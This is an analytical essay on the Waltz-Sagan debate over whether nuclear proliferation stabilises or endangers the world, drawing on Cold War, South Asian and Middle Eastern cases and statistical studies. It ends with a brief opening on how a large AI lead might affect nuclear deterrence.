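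Both men therefore require survivable forces and protection against accidents. Sagan adds the absence of preventive war, which Waltz discussed but did not list as a requirement because he thought it unlikely. Waltz also requires that a force's survival not depend on firing early, a rule Sagan does not list. Knopf (2002), in *Recasting the Proliferation Optimism-Pessimism Debate*, treats this rule as part of survivability, since a government with secure forces does not need to launch on warning.

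The lists also cover different periods, since Waltz's requirements describe an existing nuclear force and Sagan's rule about preventive war covers the years before the weaker side has one. A government can meet Waltz's requirements by its own efforts, but its rival decides whether to launch a preventive attack.

### Who wanted preventive war

Waltz did not think military leaders were more likely than civilians to recommend force in a crisis. Sagan accepted that Waltz might be right about military interventions in general. When China entered the Korean War in November 1950, Truman's senior military and civilian advisers all recommended against using the atomic bomb in Korea.

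Sagan thought preventive war was different, and gave several reasons why it should appeal to officers. People who choose a military career and spend it preparing for war tend to believe that war is inevitable in the long run, so it makes sense to them to fight while they are ahead. They are trained to equate victory with defeating the enemy's forces, whatever the political consequences. They prefer offensive plans, which let them choose the time and use procedures they have rehearsed. They also see running the defeated country afterwards as the politicians' job.

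American officers did favour preventive war. Truman publicly rejected it in 1950, and that September he fired Major General Orvil Anderson, the commandant of the Air War College, for advocating it to the press. Other generals, including Curtis LeMay and Hoyt Vandenberg, remained sympathetic in private. In 1953 and 1954 the Air War College drew up Project Control, a plan for the United States to take over Soviet airspace and threaten massive bombing unless Moscow withdrew its troops from Eastern Europe and gave up its alliance with China. General Nathan Twining, the air force chief of staff, warned the Joint Chiefs in August 1953 against a situation in which Americans had "entrusted our survival to the whims of a small group of proven barbarians". In November 1954 Admiral Arthur Radford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told the National Security Council that the chiefs could guarantee success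 in a nuclear war only "prior to Soviet achievement of atomic plenty".

Some civilians agreed with them. Sagan mentions the philosopher Bertrand Russell, the mathematician John von Neumann and Truman's navy secretary. *Historical Trends on Preemption*, a paper released by the US Defense Department, adds Winston Churchill. But Sagan found that within the American government, officers were the most persistent advocates and still favoured the idea well after two presidents had ruled it out.

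The presidents' reasons for rejecting preventive war matter as much as the officers' enthusiasm for it. Truman objected mainly on moral and domestic political grounds. NSC-68, a National Security Council paper from April 1950, argued that an atomic attack would not make Moscow surrender or stop it from dominating most of Europe and Asia. It added that many Americans would find such an attack repugnant and that relations with allies would suffer. Eisenhower had no moral objection, but he doubted that war was inevitable and could not see what the United States would do with a ruined Soviet Union. "Gain such a victory, and what do you do with it?" he asked a group of officers in June 1954.

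These reasons do not include fear of Soviet nuclear retaliation. That is a problem for Waltz, because the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949 and so had, throughout the early 1950s, at least the rudimentary capability that he expected to put an end to preventive war. Radford's argument makes sense only if a small Soviet arsenal was a bearable risk and a large one was not. But Eisenhower's objection closely resembles Waltz's own point that an attacker would have to keep striking or else occupy the country. Sagan claimed that the military arguments for preventive war might have prevailed if the presidents had not taken a broader view, not that the United States came close to launching one.

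Two further cases involve China. In the early 1960s the Joint Chiefs argued that conventional air strikes could destroy China's nuclear sites, and recommended also considering nuclear weapons. State Department officials expected a nuclear-armed China to remain weak and cautious. The White House was still tempted to attack, and officials under both Kennedy and Johnson asked Moscow to join an attack or at least accept one. Moscow refused, and Sagan says that fear of Soviet retaliation was a key reason for dropping the idea. Civilian leaders therefore did less to restrain the military than they had under Truman and Eisenhower, and the nuclear deterrent that helped prevent a strike on China was the Soviet Union's.

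After Soviet and Chinese troops clashed on their border in 1969, the Soviet military prepared for a possible strike on China's nuclear facilities, putting air force units on alert and practicing bombing runs on mock-ups of the targets. The Politburo did not approve the plan. According to Sagan, this was at least partly because the United States had put its nuclear forces on alert, which raised the risk that it would strongly oppose an attack. The political scientist David Karl, whose work Knopf discusses, draws the opposite lesson from the crisis. Karl thinks the border fighting should have been a relatively easy case for pessimists to explain, yet it ended without a full-scale war. China had tested its first bomb only five years earlier and had few means of protecting its weapons, so the outcome fits Waltz's view that crude forces deter. If Sagan is right about the American alert, however,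 China's weapons were not the only deterrent.

These cases show that officers often press for preventive war and that political leaders have so far refused to start a nuclear one. Sagan's warning about new nuclear states therefore depends on how often their leaders will be too weak to refuse, or will be officers themselves. He cites Pakistan, whose military government attacked India in 1965 to conquer Kashmir before India completed an expected build-up. Neither country had nuclear weapons at the time. Military governments do not always choose preventive war, however. Three years earlier, the same government's leader, Mohammed Ayub Khan, had rejected senior officers' advice to attack while India was fighting China.

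### Why a military might leave its weapons exposed

Waltz wrote that nuclear forces are "seldom delicate because no state wants delicate forces". He thought enough of them could survive to deter an attack "both now and as far into the future as anyone can see". Sagan replied that military organizations, not states, buy and deploy weapons, and that these organizations have several reasons to neglect the survival of those weapons.

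The first is money, because shelters and missile-carrying trains are expensive and compete for funds with the aircraft and missiles that officers value more. That preference can produce too many weapons and too little protection for them, which helps explain why the superpowers built far more warheads than Waltz thought they needed. Protecting weapons may also require new kinds of units, which existing units tend to resist. Officers who plan to strike first or to launch on warning may see no need for weapons that can survive an attack. Because organizations tend to learn from failure, they may not discover that their forces were vulnerable until an enemy has destroyed those forces.

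The US Air Force is the clearest example. In the mid-1950s its Strategic Air Command (SAC) planned to send its bombers in a crisis to bases close to the Soviet Union. The practice dated from the Second World War, when nobody was bombing the air force's long-range bases. Air force rules also required SAC to crowd the buildings on each base together to save money on pipes and roads. Civilian analysts at RAND, led by Wohlstetter, showed that a surprise attack could destroy the bombers on these bases. SAC officers resisted the study because they feared embarrassment before Congress and outside interference in their operations. The plans changed only after the analysts bypassed SAC and briefed senior air force leaders.

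The navy was slow to support the submarine-launched missiles that are now the most secure part of the American arsenal. Senior officers feared the missiles would take money from traditional programmes, and thought SAC should pay for them. Many submariners believed their job was to sink ships. The missile's naval supporters had to win the backing of the Killian Committee, a group of civilian advisers. The air force, devoted to its bombers, likewise neglected long-range missiles. As late as 1956, LeMay ranked the intercontinental missile sixth among the air force's weapons priorities, behind four new aircraft and a cruise missile.

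Waltz can fairly point out that the United States ended up with secure forces. But the air force and navy cases count against his claim that states get them easily, because outsiders had to push both services. The cases do not show how long the services would have taken on their own, and Sagan says it is unclear when or whether the navy would have built a large missile force without civilian pressure.

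Routines can also reveal weapons that a state has tried to hide. Soviet crews in Cuba in 1962 laid out their air defence batteries in the same star-shaped pattern that they used at home, and American analysts recognized it. In the Soviet Union, triple fences and wide curves in the access roads marked the sites of secret silos. The fences protected warheads from theft and the curves made room for deliveries of long missiles, but both also helped an enemy target the silos.

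The most serious Soviet failure concerned submarines. The Soviet navy sent many messages to its missile submarine base at Petropavlovsk through a cable under the Sea of Okhotsk, and did not encrypt them because it believed Americans could not spy in such protected waters. It had even put up a sign on the beach telling fishermen not to anchor near the cable. In the early 1970s the crew of an American submarine, the USS *Halibut*, found the cable and tapped it. Sagan reports that the United States then knew when and where Soviet missile submarines would patrol in the Pacific, and could keep an attack submarine behind each of them. The Soviet General Staff went on using the cable until an American spying for Moscow revealed the tap.

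This case is more damaging to Waltz's argument than the others because he relies on an attacker probably missing some weapons. That is likely when the attacker has to find each submarine separately, but the cable exposed the whole Pacific patrol at once. Waltz also assumes that an attacker can never be sure it has found every weapon, but here the United States knew the submarines were exposed while the Soviet Union believed they were safe. The Soviet Union still had silos and bombers, so the United States was far from being able to carry out a disarming first strike. A state with only a few submarines would have had much less left to retaliate with.

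Sagan's example of an attacker exploiting a routine comes from a conventional war. In June 1967 Egypt had twice as many combat aircraft as Israel, and President Nasser said publicly that Israel's fear of the Egyptian air force was a deterrent. But the Egyptians had parked most of their planes wing to wing on the runways, so that pilots could take off quickly to attack. They also flew patrols at dawn, when they expected trouble, and ended them at 7.30 every morning. The Israelis attacked at 7.45, while the patrol planes were refuelling and the crews were at breakfast, and destroyed almost the whole force within hours.

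The comparison with nuclear weapons is imperfect, because Israel could succeed even if some Egyptian aircraft escaped, whereas an attacker on a nuclear force might lose a city to a single surviving weapon. But the example does show that the number of weapons a country has is a poor guide to how many would survive an attack, and that an enemy can learn a schedule by watching.

China took far longer to protect its nuclear weapons than Waltz's argument would suggest. It tested a bomb in 1964 but had no secure second-strike force until the early 1980s, when it deployed mobile intermediate-range missiles, intercontinental missiles and submarine missiles. Soviet threats in 1969 had given it a motive to act sooner. Sagan accepts that technical problems and the turmoil of the Cultural Revolution caused some of the delay, but he found that the officers in charge of the missiles kept asking for more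 without working to protect the ones they had. Better camouflage and cave bases came only after 1975, when Mao Zedong approved a report from a weapons institute that recommended them.

Nobody attacked China during those years, which suggests that a small, exposed force may be enough to deter a superpower. But the case counts against Waltz's belief that states quickly make their forces hard to destroy. And if exposed forces deter only because an attacker cannot be sure of finding every weapon, deterrence lasts only as long as the attacker's intelligence stays poor.

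In the 2003 second edition of the joint book, Waltz returned to the question of a first strike. Knopf quotes him as writing that its advantage "is insignificant if the cost of gaining it is half a dozen cities". Knopf thinks he missed the point, because leaders who believe that an attack is already on its way may be choosing between losing twelve cities and losing six. Destroying half of the enemy's weapons on the ground could then look worthwhile, even though the rest would get through. Waltz's reply therefore covers only a first strike by leaders who do not believe an attack is coming.

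### Normal accidents

Waltz dismissed the danger of accidents quickly. He wrote that all nuclear states had started with crude forces and had managed to control their weapons, even when relations between them were at their worst. New states would have "every incentive" to do the same. Sagan did not dispute this incentive, but he asked whether any organization can be as careful as it wants to be.

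His answer builds on Perrow's *Normal Accidents*, a study of nuclear power plants, chemical works, oil tankers and similar systems. Perrow argued that serious accidents are inevitable over time in systems that combine interactive complexity with tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that the parts of a system can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot easily understand. Tight coupling means that the steps follow quickly and in a fixed order, with little slack for anyone to stop and correct a mistake. When a complex system is tightly coupled, the first fault sets off others before people understand it, whereas loose coupling gives them time to work out what has gone wrong.

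Large nuclear arsenals have both features. Their sensors, communications and weapons are necessarily complex, and Sagan points out that governments couple them tightly on purpose so that they can retaliate promptly under attack. The political scientist Peter Feaver calls the resulting demands the always/never dilemma, because the weapons must always work when legitimately ordered to and never work otherwise. Sagan wrote in *The Limits of Safety* that political authorities had asked the military commands "to do the impossible" (quoted in the blog post *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*).

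The usual remedy is redundancy, or adding backups. If each of two safeguards fails once in a hundred emergencies, and the failures are independent, both will fail only once in ten thousand. But suppose that in one emergency out of a thousand, a single fault disables both. This common-cause failure raises the combined rate to about one in nine hundred. A third safeguard with the same weakness would lower the rate only to about one in a thousand. More backups also make the system harder to understand, so the people running it may not know about a shared weakness.

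The US Air Force's base at Thule in Greenland shows how a backup can create a new danger. At the end of the 1950s the United States built radars there to detect Soviet missiles, and SAC planned to launch its bombers if they gave warning. If the radar link went dead, officers would not know whether the equipment had failed or a Soviet bomb had destroyed it. The North American Air Defense Command (NORAD) therefore installed sensors at the base to detect a nuclear explosion. SAC wanted its own check, so it kept overhead a circling B-52 bomber whose crew could report whether the base was still there.

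The bomber was part of the airborne alert force, which flew with hydrogen bombs on board. If it had crashed on the base at Thule and a bomb had exploded, the radar and the bomber's radio would have gone silent, and the sensors would have reported a nuclear explosion. All three would have indicated a Soviet attack. According to Sagan, nobody in the Pentagon or at SAC headquarters had imagined this. In January 1968 a B-52 on this mission did crash, on the sea ice a few miles from the base. The conventional explosives in its bombs went off, but there was no nuclear explosion. Civilian officials cancelled the airborne alert that year, but SAC continued to plan flights over Thule with nuclear weapons in future crises.

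Three incidents from the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 show other ways in which procedures can misfire:

- At Vandenberg Air Force Base in California, SAC secretly put nuclear warheads on nine of its ten test missiles. It then launched the tenth across the Pacific, because the schedule called for a test. Nobody responsible considered that Soviet intelligence might know about the warheads and mistake the test for an attack.
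- At Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, officers rigged their missiles so that they could launch them without anyone else's help, in serious violation of the safety rules. When investigators came after the crisis, someone altered the evidence to keep higher authorities from finding out.
- On 28 October NORAD received word that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Tampa, Florida. A radar operator had loaded a test tape that simulated such an attack, and officers discovered the mistake only when Tampa did not explode.

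Sagan found that the military changed none of the relevant procedures afterwards, and that American commands repeated many of the dangerous operations during the alert of October 1973. He attributes this to the politics of blame. Commanders can escape responsibility for an accident by blaming an operator, and firing the operator is cheaper than redesigning the system. Operators know this, so they have good reason to hide their mistakes. Strong military discipline ought to make people careful, but it can also make them protect their unit's reputation.

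Waltz's defenders can read the same incidents as successes, because in each case something prevented a disaster. After the Tampa warning, for example, officers waited to see whether a bomb would go off. They could do so because a single explosion in Florida would have left most American forces intact. Waltz's rule that nuclear forces must not depend on firing early is meant to allow this kind of delay. But the rule protects only states that follow it, and a government that expected to lose its weapons within minutes might not have waited.

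Near misses alone cannot show how likely a war was, since that depends on how many more things would have had to go wrong. The American record is also hard to generalize from. Although the United States may be a tough test of whether officers obey civilians, it is an easy test of normal accidents theory, because only the Soviet Union had an arsenal of comparable size and complexity. An arsenal of ten weapons in a locked store has fewer parts that can interact.

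### Are new nuclear states more dangerous?

Sagan thought several disadvantages would outweigh this advantage. Poor states may be unable to afford good safety devices. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq's bomb design packed in so much uranium that one inspector thought it might go off if it fell off a desk. States that build weapons in secret allow little outside criticism of their safety practices, and they cannot carry out the full-scale tests that help engineers design safer weapons. Neighbouring states also have less time to check a warning of attack. The United States and the Soviet Union had many hours in the bomber age, while India and Pakistan, or the two Koreas, would have only a few minutes from the start.

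A leader who fears that an enemy will kill him and cut his communications may let local commanders decide when to fire. Waltz's side expected new nuclear states to avoid this, because their rulers fear coups. Saddam Hussein nevertheless gave his officers this authority during the Gulf War, for 50 chemical warheads and 25 missiles carrying biological weapons. They had orders to fire them at Israel if they believed that Baghdad had suffered a nuclear attack, and they might have inferred one merely from losing contact with the capital. They might also have mistaken a large conventional explosion for a nuclear one. When American bombers hit an ammunition store near Basra on 28 January 1991, the explosion was so large that both the Soviet and the Israeli governments contacted Washington to ask about it.

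Waltz was also not worried about civil unrest in a nuclear state. He doubted that rivals for power would use nuclear weapons at home, asking, "Who would they aim at?" This is a fair reply to fears of deliberate use, but unrest can also lead people to take risks with weapons they do not want to use. In October 1966, during the Cultural Revolution, Marshal Nie Rongzhen had a missile with a live nuclear warhead fired 800 kilometres across China. He knew the dangers, but the weapons programme needed a public success to protect it from political radicals.

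None of these episodes led to an accidental or unauthorized nuclear explosion, and Waltz's prediction has held for new nuclear states as well as old ones. But he reasoned that states would keep their weapons safe because it is in their interest, and Sagan's evidence makes that inference hard to accept. Waltz's reply now rests on the record itself and on the point that small arsenals can be simpler to guard.

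### Two theories that can both be true

Sagan presented organization theory as a rival to Waltz's account, and other scholars have judged it as one. In Knopf's survey of this research, several writers conclude that Waltz's theory better fits the behaviour of nuclear states, including India and Pakistan. Knopf thinks they applied the wrong test. Sagan does not need to show that organizations defeat deterrence in most crises, because one failure could matter more than all the successes. Feaver argued that a theory that predicted peace correctly 99.5 per cent of the time would be a triumph of social science, but would still not make the spread of nuclear weapons a trivial matter. If each of a hundred crises had a 99.5 per cent chance of ending without nuclear war, the chance of at least one nuclear war would be about 39 per cent.

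On this reading, Waltz explains why nuclear states usually avoid war and Sagan explains the exceptions. But Sagan made a stronger claim, that military biases and routines "will lead to" failures of deterrence. His evidence supports the weaker claim that they can cause such failures, though nobody knows how often.

The reviewer in The National Interest objected that Sagan's complaints all concern poor management, so he seems to concede that a world of well-run, survivable arsenals would be peaceful. That is true, though Sagan doubts that good management will spread along with the weapons. Washington could encourage civilian control in new nuclear states, but he expects such efforts to work best "precisely where they are least needed". It could share warning systems and advice on protecting weapons, but new nuclear states would hesitate to reveal their weaknesses. Safety technology might even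 do harm if it persuaded them that they could keep large arsenals on high alert.

Sagan preferred to make the older nuclear powers more like the new ones, with very small arsenals, civilians in charge of the warheads, and weapon parts stored away from the missiles and aircraft. Such an arsenal is loosely coupled, so a false alarm or a rebellious officer can do much less harm. It also takes longer to use, so the government has to be confident that no enemy could find and destroy the warheads before its crews put the weapons together.

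## What the nuclear record shows so far

Waltz and Sagan argued mainly from Cold War cases they had chosen themselves. Statistical comparisons of nuclear and non-nuclear states and later events in South Asia and the Middle East offer a more independent check.

### Do nuclear-armed states fight each other less?

Most statistical studies compare how often pairs of states fight in a given year when both, one or neither has nuclear weapons, and try to adjust for other influences such as distance and alliances. In *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis*, Rauchhaus (2009) found that the odds of war drop steeply when both states have nuclear weapons and rise when only one does. He also found signs that nuclear pairs take more risks in minor disputes. Strategists call this combination the stability-instability paradox. If neither side expects a nuclear war, a small conventional one looks safer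 to start.

Bell and Miller (2015), in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, disputed both findings. Earlier work had implied that nuclear pairs were some 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war, an estimate they traced to a computational error. Using methods they considered more appropriate, they found that nuclear pairs were not significantly less likely to go to war, and were neither more nor less belligerent in small disputes. This does not rule out an effect, because nuclear pairs are so few and wars so rare that even a large effect could fail a test of statistical significance.

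Bell and Miller found more low-level conflict, though not more war, between pairs of states where only one had nuclear weapons. They thought this was because states expand their interests after getting the bomb. *Does the Bomb Really Embolden?* (2023), a reanalysis, criticizes them for pooling all pairs of states as if they were alike. When it allowed for differences between pairs, the emboldening effect looked weaker, but a deterrent effect held up.

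Bailo and Goldsmith's *No paradox here?* (2021) shows why the choice of state pairs matters so much. They scored conflict between states for each year from 1954 to 2010 by combining the level of hostility with the number of deaths. A score of zero meant no military dispute that year.

| States with nuclear weapons | Pairs | Years of data, all pairs | Average conflict score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 44 | 1,115 | 0.25 |
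| One | 1,627 | 51,484 | 0.04 |
| Neither | 13,813 | 513,622 | 0.01 |

In the table, the rate of conflict is 25 times as high for nuclear pairs as for non-nuclear pairs, but this doesn't show that the weapons cause conflict. States that build nuclear weapons usually have enemies, while most non-nuclear pairs are like Tanzania and Turkey, which have nothing to fight about. Conflict also varies widely among the nuclear pairs. Twenty-five of the 44, including Britain and France, had none, while India and Pakistan account for more than a quarter of the conflict but only 21 of the 1,115 years.

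To get a fairer comparison, Bailo and Goldsmith gave each of three pairs of rivals an artificial twin, a weighted blend of other pairs whose conflicts followed a similar pattern before both rivals had nuclear weapons. The twin for India and Pakistan is 57 per cent Egypt and Israel, 32 per cent Greece and Turkey, and the rest two Latin American pairs. After 1990, when they date Pakistan's bomb, India and Pakistan became much more violent than their twin. China and India stayed close to theirs, and North Korea and the United States fell below theirs, although that last comparison covers only four years.

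The paradox therefore appeared in one of the three cases, the one that had helped make the theory popular. Even there, an insurgency in Indian-administered Kashmir began at about the time Pakistan got the bomb, and could have increased the violence on its own.

If the paradox holds, its converse should too. Trager's *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* presents a model in which conventional war becomes much less likely when one side has an incentive to strike first with nuclear weapons. Less secure forces might then make wars rarer but more dangerous.

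Other work suggests that nuclear weapons change how states fight more than whether they quarrel. Beardsley and Asal (2009), in *Nuclear weapons as shields*, examined all international crises from 1945 to 2000 and found that opponents of nuclear states held back from violence, but crises were about as frequent. Atwell and Logan (2026), in *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, found that pairs of nuclear states are significantly more likely than other pairs to fight indirectly. This fits Waltz's claim that nuclear weapons keep the remaining wars small and peripheral, though other countries may suffer more of the harm as a result.

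### Stability or luck

No statistical study can measure the risk of nuclear war directly, because two nuclear-armed states have never fought one. The absence of such a war since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949 is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. With a constant annual risk of 1 per cent, the chance of getting through 77 years without a nuclear war was 46 per cent. With a risk of 0.1 per cent, it was 93 per cent. The peace is therefore only about twice as likely under the lower risk, which is not enough to choose between them. Yet the chance of a nuclear war over the next century would be about 10 per cent at the lower risk and 63 per cent at the higher one.

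The record makes very high annual risks implausible. If the risk of nuclear war had been 4 per cent a year, the chance of going 77 years without one would have been about 4 per cent. Waltz could argue that the risk probably fell as governments learned to live with the weapons, and Sagan could argue that it rises whenever an inexperienced government acquires them. Neither claim can be tested by counting nuclear wars, because there have been none.

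The long absence of a general war among the great powers is better evidence for Waltz, since such wars used to happen, but it is not conclusive either. If the average rate had remained about one war every 40 years, a gap as long as the one since 1945 would still occur about 13 per cent of the time.

### India and Pakistan

India and Pakistan should be hard for Waltz to explain, because they share a border, dispute Kashmir and had fought three wars before either had a usable nuclear arsenal. In 1998, the year both countries tested nuclear weapons, the political scientist Devin Hagerty concluded in a study of the region that "nuclear states do not fight wars with each other".

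India and Pakistan fought a war the next spring. Pakistani soldiers posing as local insurgents occupied mountain posts near Kargil, on the Indian side of the Line of Control that divides Kashmir. India spent almost two months driving them out, and more than 1,000 soldiers died. That is just above the usual threshold for a war, so with slightly fewer deaths the conflict would not have counted against Hagerty's rule.

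Sagan (2001), in *The Perils of Proliferation in South Asia*, blamed the war largely on the Pakistani army's habits. Its planners concentrated on surprise and neglected how India and the rest of the world would react. Senior officers also believed that a stable nuclear balance let them attack safely in Kashmir. At the height of the fighting, they insisted there was no chance of a full-scale war, while Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif said he was trying to avoid a nuclear one. The officers' confidence came from a belief close to Waltz's theory, so the theory offers little protection against this mistake.

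Waltz can point to India's restraint in the war. Indian aircraft and troops stayed on their own side of the line, even though attacking Pakistani supply routes would have made their task easier. Scholars disagree about why. The political scientist Paul Kapur cites India's army chief, who said that the government wanted international support. Sumit Ganguly, another specialist on the region, replies that an angry public and an approaching election would have outweighed foreign opinion, and infers that Indian leaders feared nuclear escalation. Bailo and Goldsmith think the available evidence cannot settle the question.

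According to Sagan, both governments concluded that firmness had worked or would have worked. Indian officials believed that their threat to widen the war had forced Pakistan to retreat. The generals who overthrew Sharif that October maintained that he had lost his nerve.

India's responses to later militant attacks have become steadily bolder. South Asian Voices (2025) traces them from a large mobilization in 2001 to raids across the Line of Control in 2016 and an air strike on undisputed Pakistani territory in 2019. On 22 April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement, and responded more boldly than it had in 2019.

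The Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025) reconstructs what followed. On 7 May India struck nine sites, including two in cities in the Pakistani heartland, and Pakistan appears to have shot down several Indian aircraft. Both sides then attacked each other with drones. Early on 10 May, India hit at least eleven military sites, many of them air bases, and Pakistan fired conventionally armed ballistic missiles. The two militaries agreed to a ceasefire that afternoon, after American diplomats relayed messages between the governments. Fewer than 200 people died, far fewer than at Kargil, but the strikes reached much deeper into both countries.

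Waltz's supporters can cite the outcome as evidence for his view. India had the upper hand by the last night and chose to stop. It also avoided army movements that threatened an invasion, which Pakistan regards as a reason to use nuclear weapons. The Stimson Center concludes that both sides carefully limited their escalation, even when one side's move surprised the other.

Sagan's supporters can point to the Nur Khan air base, one of the places India hit on 10 May. It lies little more than a kilometre from the headquarters that plans Pakistan's nuclear operations. *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis* (McClafferty, 2026) draws on interviews with 30 experts and former officials from the two countries. One former Indian officer called the location a message that India could reach anywhere in Pakistan, while others denied that India had meant to threaten nuclear facilities. If Indian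 officers disagreed about what the strike meant, Pakistani commanders could hardly be sure of its meaning. That morning Pakistan's military announced a meeting of the body that controls the country's nuclear weapons, and about three hours later the defence minister said that nobody had scheduled one.

In 2001 Sagan warned that Indian plans to bomb Pakistani air bases could weaken Pakistan's control over its nuclear weapons and pressure it to use them before losing them. India later bombed the bases. Sagan was right about what a military might do without fully considering the nuclear danger, but Pakistan did not use its weapons.

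The next crisis may be harder to contain, because each side again believes that it controlled the last one. McClafferty's Indian interviewees thought India had shown that it can fight a conventional war without provoking a nuclear one. Pakistan says its response removed that option. One interviewee expected the next confrontation to begin at the level of violence where the last one ended.

### Attacks on nuclear programmes

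After Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq started again, as Waltz expected. It set up a larger, secret programme to enrich uranium, which ended only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War and had to admit inspectors. Defenders of the Israeli attack answer that Iraq still had no bomb ten years later. Syria is a better example for them, since it never rebuilt the reactor that Israel destroyed in 2007.

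Iran had a much larger programme, with enrichment plants at several sites and thousands of trained staff. Israel attacked it on 13 June 2025, and nine days later American bombers struck Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. The strikes badly damaged the plants, but Iran then restricted international inspections, and inspectors could no longer verify the location of about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Israel and the United States attacked Iran again in 2026. Waltz's argument would lead one to expect this need to return within a year, although repeated attacks can still delay a bomb if the attacker is willing to continue.

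The Middle Eastern cases support Sagan's warning that the period before a state has nuclear weapons is dangerous. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2009), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, found that fear of retaliation or international condemnation does not deter states from attacking nuclear programmes. States are more likely to attack when they think the target might use nuclear weapons or otherwise behave aggressively. Governments that doubt Waltz's view of new nuclear states may therefore start the wars he considered pointless.

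The same cases fit Sagan's account of military pressure for preventive war less well, because elected leaders ordered the attacks in 1981 and 2025. India fits his account more closely. In the early 1980s senior Indian officers recommended bombing Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta, but Indira Gandhi's government rejected the plan. Sagan also presents evidence that the army chief, General Krishnaswami Sundarji, designed a vast exercise in 1986–87 to provoke Pakistan into giving India an excuse for war. In January 1987 Sundarji told Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi that India's cities could be protected from a counterattack, but could not say how. An adviser argued that there was too much to lose, and his view prevailed. Even a possible Pakistani bomb helped deter an attack, much as Waltz would have predicted.

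No state has yet tried to disarm a rival known to have nuclear weapons. North Korea has tested them since 2006 without an attack on its nuclear sites, although its artillery could already devastate Seoul. In June 2025 Ukrainian drones damaged nuclear-capable bombers at Russian bases but left Russia's missiles and submarines intact. The danger of preventive attack seems to fall sharply once a state has nuclear weapons, as long as its rivals doubt they could destroy them all.

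### Why great powers kept competing

Waltz blamed domestic politics for an arms race that he considered pointless. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, in *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution* (2020), and Brendan Green, in *The Revolution That Failed* (2020), explain the arms race in a way that is less favorable to his theory. They argue that governments competed because a secure second-strike force is hard to build and a rival's new technology may make it vulnerable.

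On this view, it was reasonable for the United States to seek an advantage by trying to build more accurate missiles and track Soviet submarines, and for the Soviet Union to respond by trying to protect its forces. Lieber and Press add that even a state with a secure arsenal still needs conventional strength. A state losing a conventional war might use nuclear weapons to stop it, so its opponents also need ways to prevent or respond to nuclear use.

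Stephen Walt writes in *Rethinking the "Nuclear Revolution"* that he developed similar doubts after teaching Waltz's side of the argument for years. He still accepted its basic logic, but he noticed that the United States thought it needed a large navy, air force and army for its security even though it could devastate any attacker.

However, heavy spending on conventional forces may be consistent with nuclear deterrence. Schram's *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* models wars that can become nuclear by accident. In the model, stronger conventional forces change both the balance of power and the length of a war, and therefore the chance of an accident. Under some conditions, a state needs larger conventional forces to deter an attack than it would without the nuclear risk.

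Waltz's defenders can also reply that states may compete for advantages that turn out to be useless. The political scientist Matthew Kroenig found that states with larger nuclear arsenals tend to win crises. Higgins et al., in *Survivability Not Superiority*, recalculated the uncertainty in his estimate and found that the advantage was no longer statistically significant. A survivable arsenal had the most consistent link with success, though they stress that nuclear crises are too rare for firm conclusions. *Standoffs*, a study of more than 200 explicit threats meant to make another state change its behaviour, argues that nuclear threats are credible for self-defence but not for coercion, because carrying them out would do the coercing state too much harm.

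This reply answers the claim that superiority brought benefits, but it does not show that the competition was unnecessary. If the Soviet Union had stopped hiding and hardening its missiles, the United States might have gained an advantage worth having. Both superpowers could have managed with fewer warheads, as Waltz said, but they could not have stopped working to protect their forces from attack. On this point the record supports Wohlstetter's view that deterrence needed constant effort more than Waltz's view that it was easy to maintain.

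### Which conditions the record supports

The best supported of Waltz's assumptions is that leaders fear nuclear retaliation, even from a small arsenal. India has much stronger conventional forces than Pakistan, but it stopped short of invading in every crisis after 1998. Other motives may have contributed, as Kapur argued about Kargil, but without fear of retaliation, they would have to explain the same restraint under several governments and after very different provocations.

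The evidence on survivable forces is mixed. According to Sagan, Indian intelligence identified planned Pakistani missile sites from the communications terminals nearby. Wide curves in the roads also revealed Pakistani missile garages, as they had revealed Soviet silos. Pakistan's weapons deterred India anyway, which supports Waltz's view that doubt about destroying every weapon is enough to deter an attacker. But such cases cannot show what a government would do if it were confident of finding and destroying all of a rival's weapons.

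Leaders have easily seen that a nuclear war would be a disaster, but they have found it much harder to judge the steps that might lead to one. In May 2025 India described its strikes on Pakistani air defences as a response to a drone attack the night before. Pakistan publicly denied launching one, so many Pakistanis saw the strikes as fresh aggression. Waltz's simple calculation about the final damage helped to limit the fighting, but neither side could use it to predict how the other would interpret the next strike.

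States have controlled their weapons well enough to prevent an accidental nuclear explosion, but not well enough to justify Waltz's confidence. In March 2022 India accidentally launched an unarmed cruise missile into Pakistan. It was peacetime, and Pakistan did not retaliate. McClafferty points out that a similar accident during the fighting of 2025 could have looked like a deliberate attack.

The nuclear record is least informative about rapid change. Nuclear weapons spread slowly, and the main improvements in missiles and submarines took years to build and deploy, so rivals had time to respond. The peace since 1945 is therefore poor evidence of how nuclear states would behave if one of them gained a decisive advantage within months.

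## Two forecasts of what a large AI lead would do to deterrence

No nuclear state has gained that kind of advantage over another, so forecasts of the effects of a large AI capability gap have to rest on costs, engineering and guesses about how leaders would act. Some writers expect that a wide enough gap would let one state disarm the others, or credibly threaten to. Others think even a much weaker state could keep its opponent too unsure of success to try.

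Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that if deterrence survives, the first country to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) will not "rule the world". AGI means AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. The leading country could win proxy wars, because nuclear threats are not credible over distant stakes, but it could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. If the United States lost the race, it might have to accept Chinese expansion in the South China Sea but could still protect its own territory. If deterrence breaks, the leader could demand tribute from other states or annex them.

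Goldstein, a philosopher, and Salib, a law professor, do not commit to either outcome. They point out that nuclear weapons are old technology. The first bombs contained no computers, and today's weapons are not networked, so an AI has less to hack than people might suppose. It might still attack the systems that transmit launch orders. They think the most common mistake about AI is to underestimate it, and the second most common is to assume it can do anything.

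### Too expensive rather than impossible

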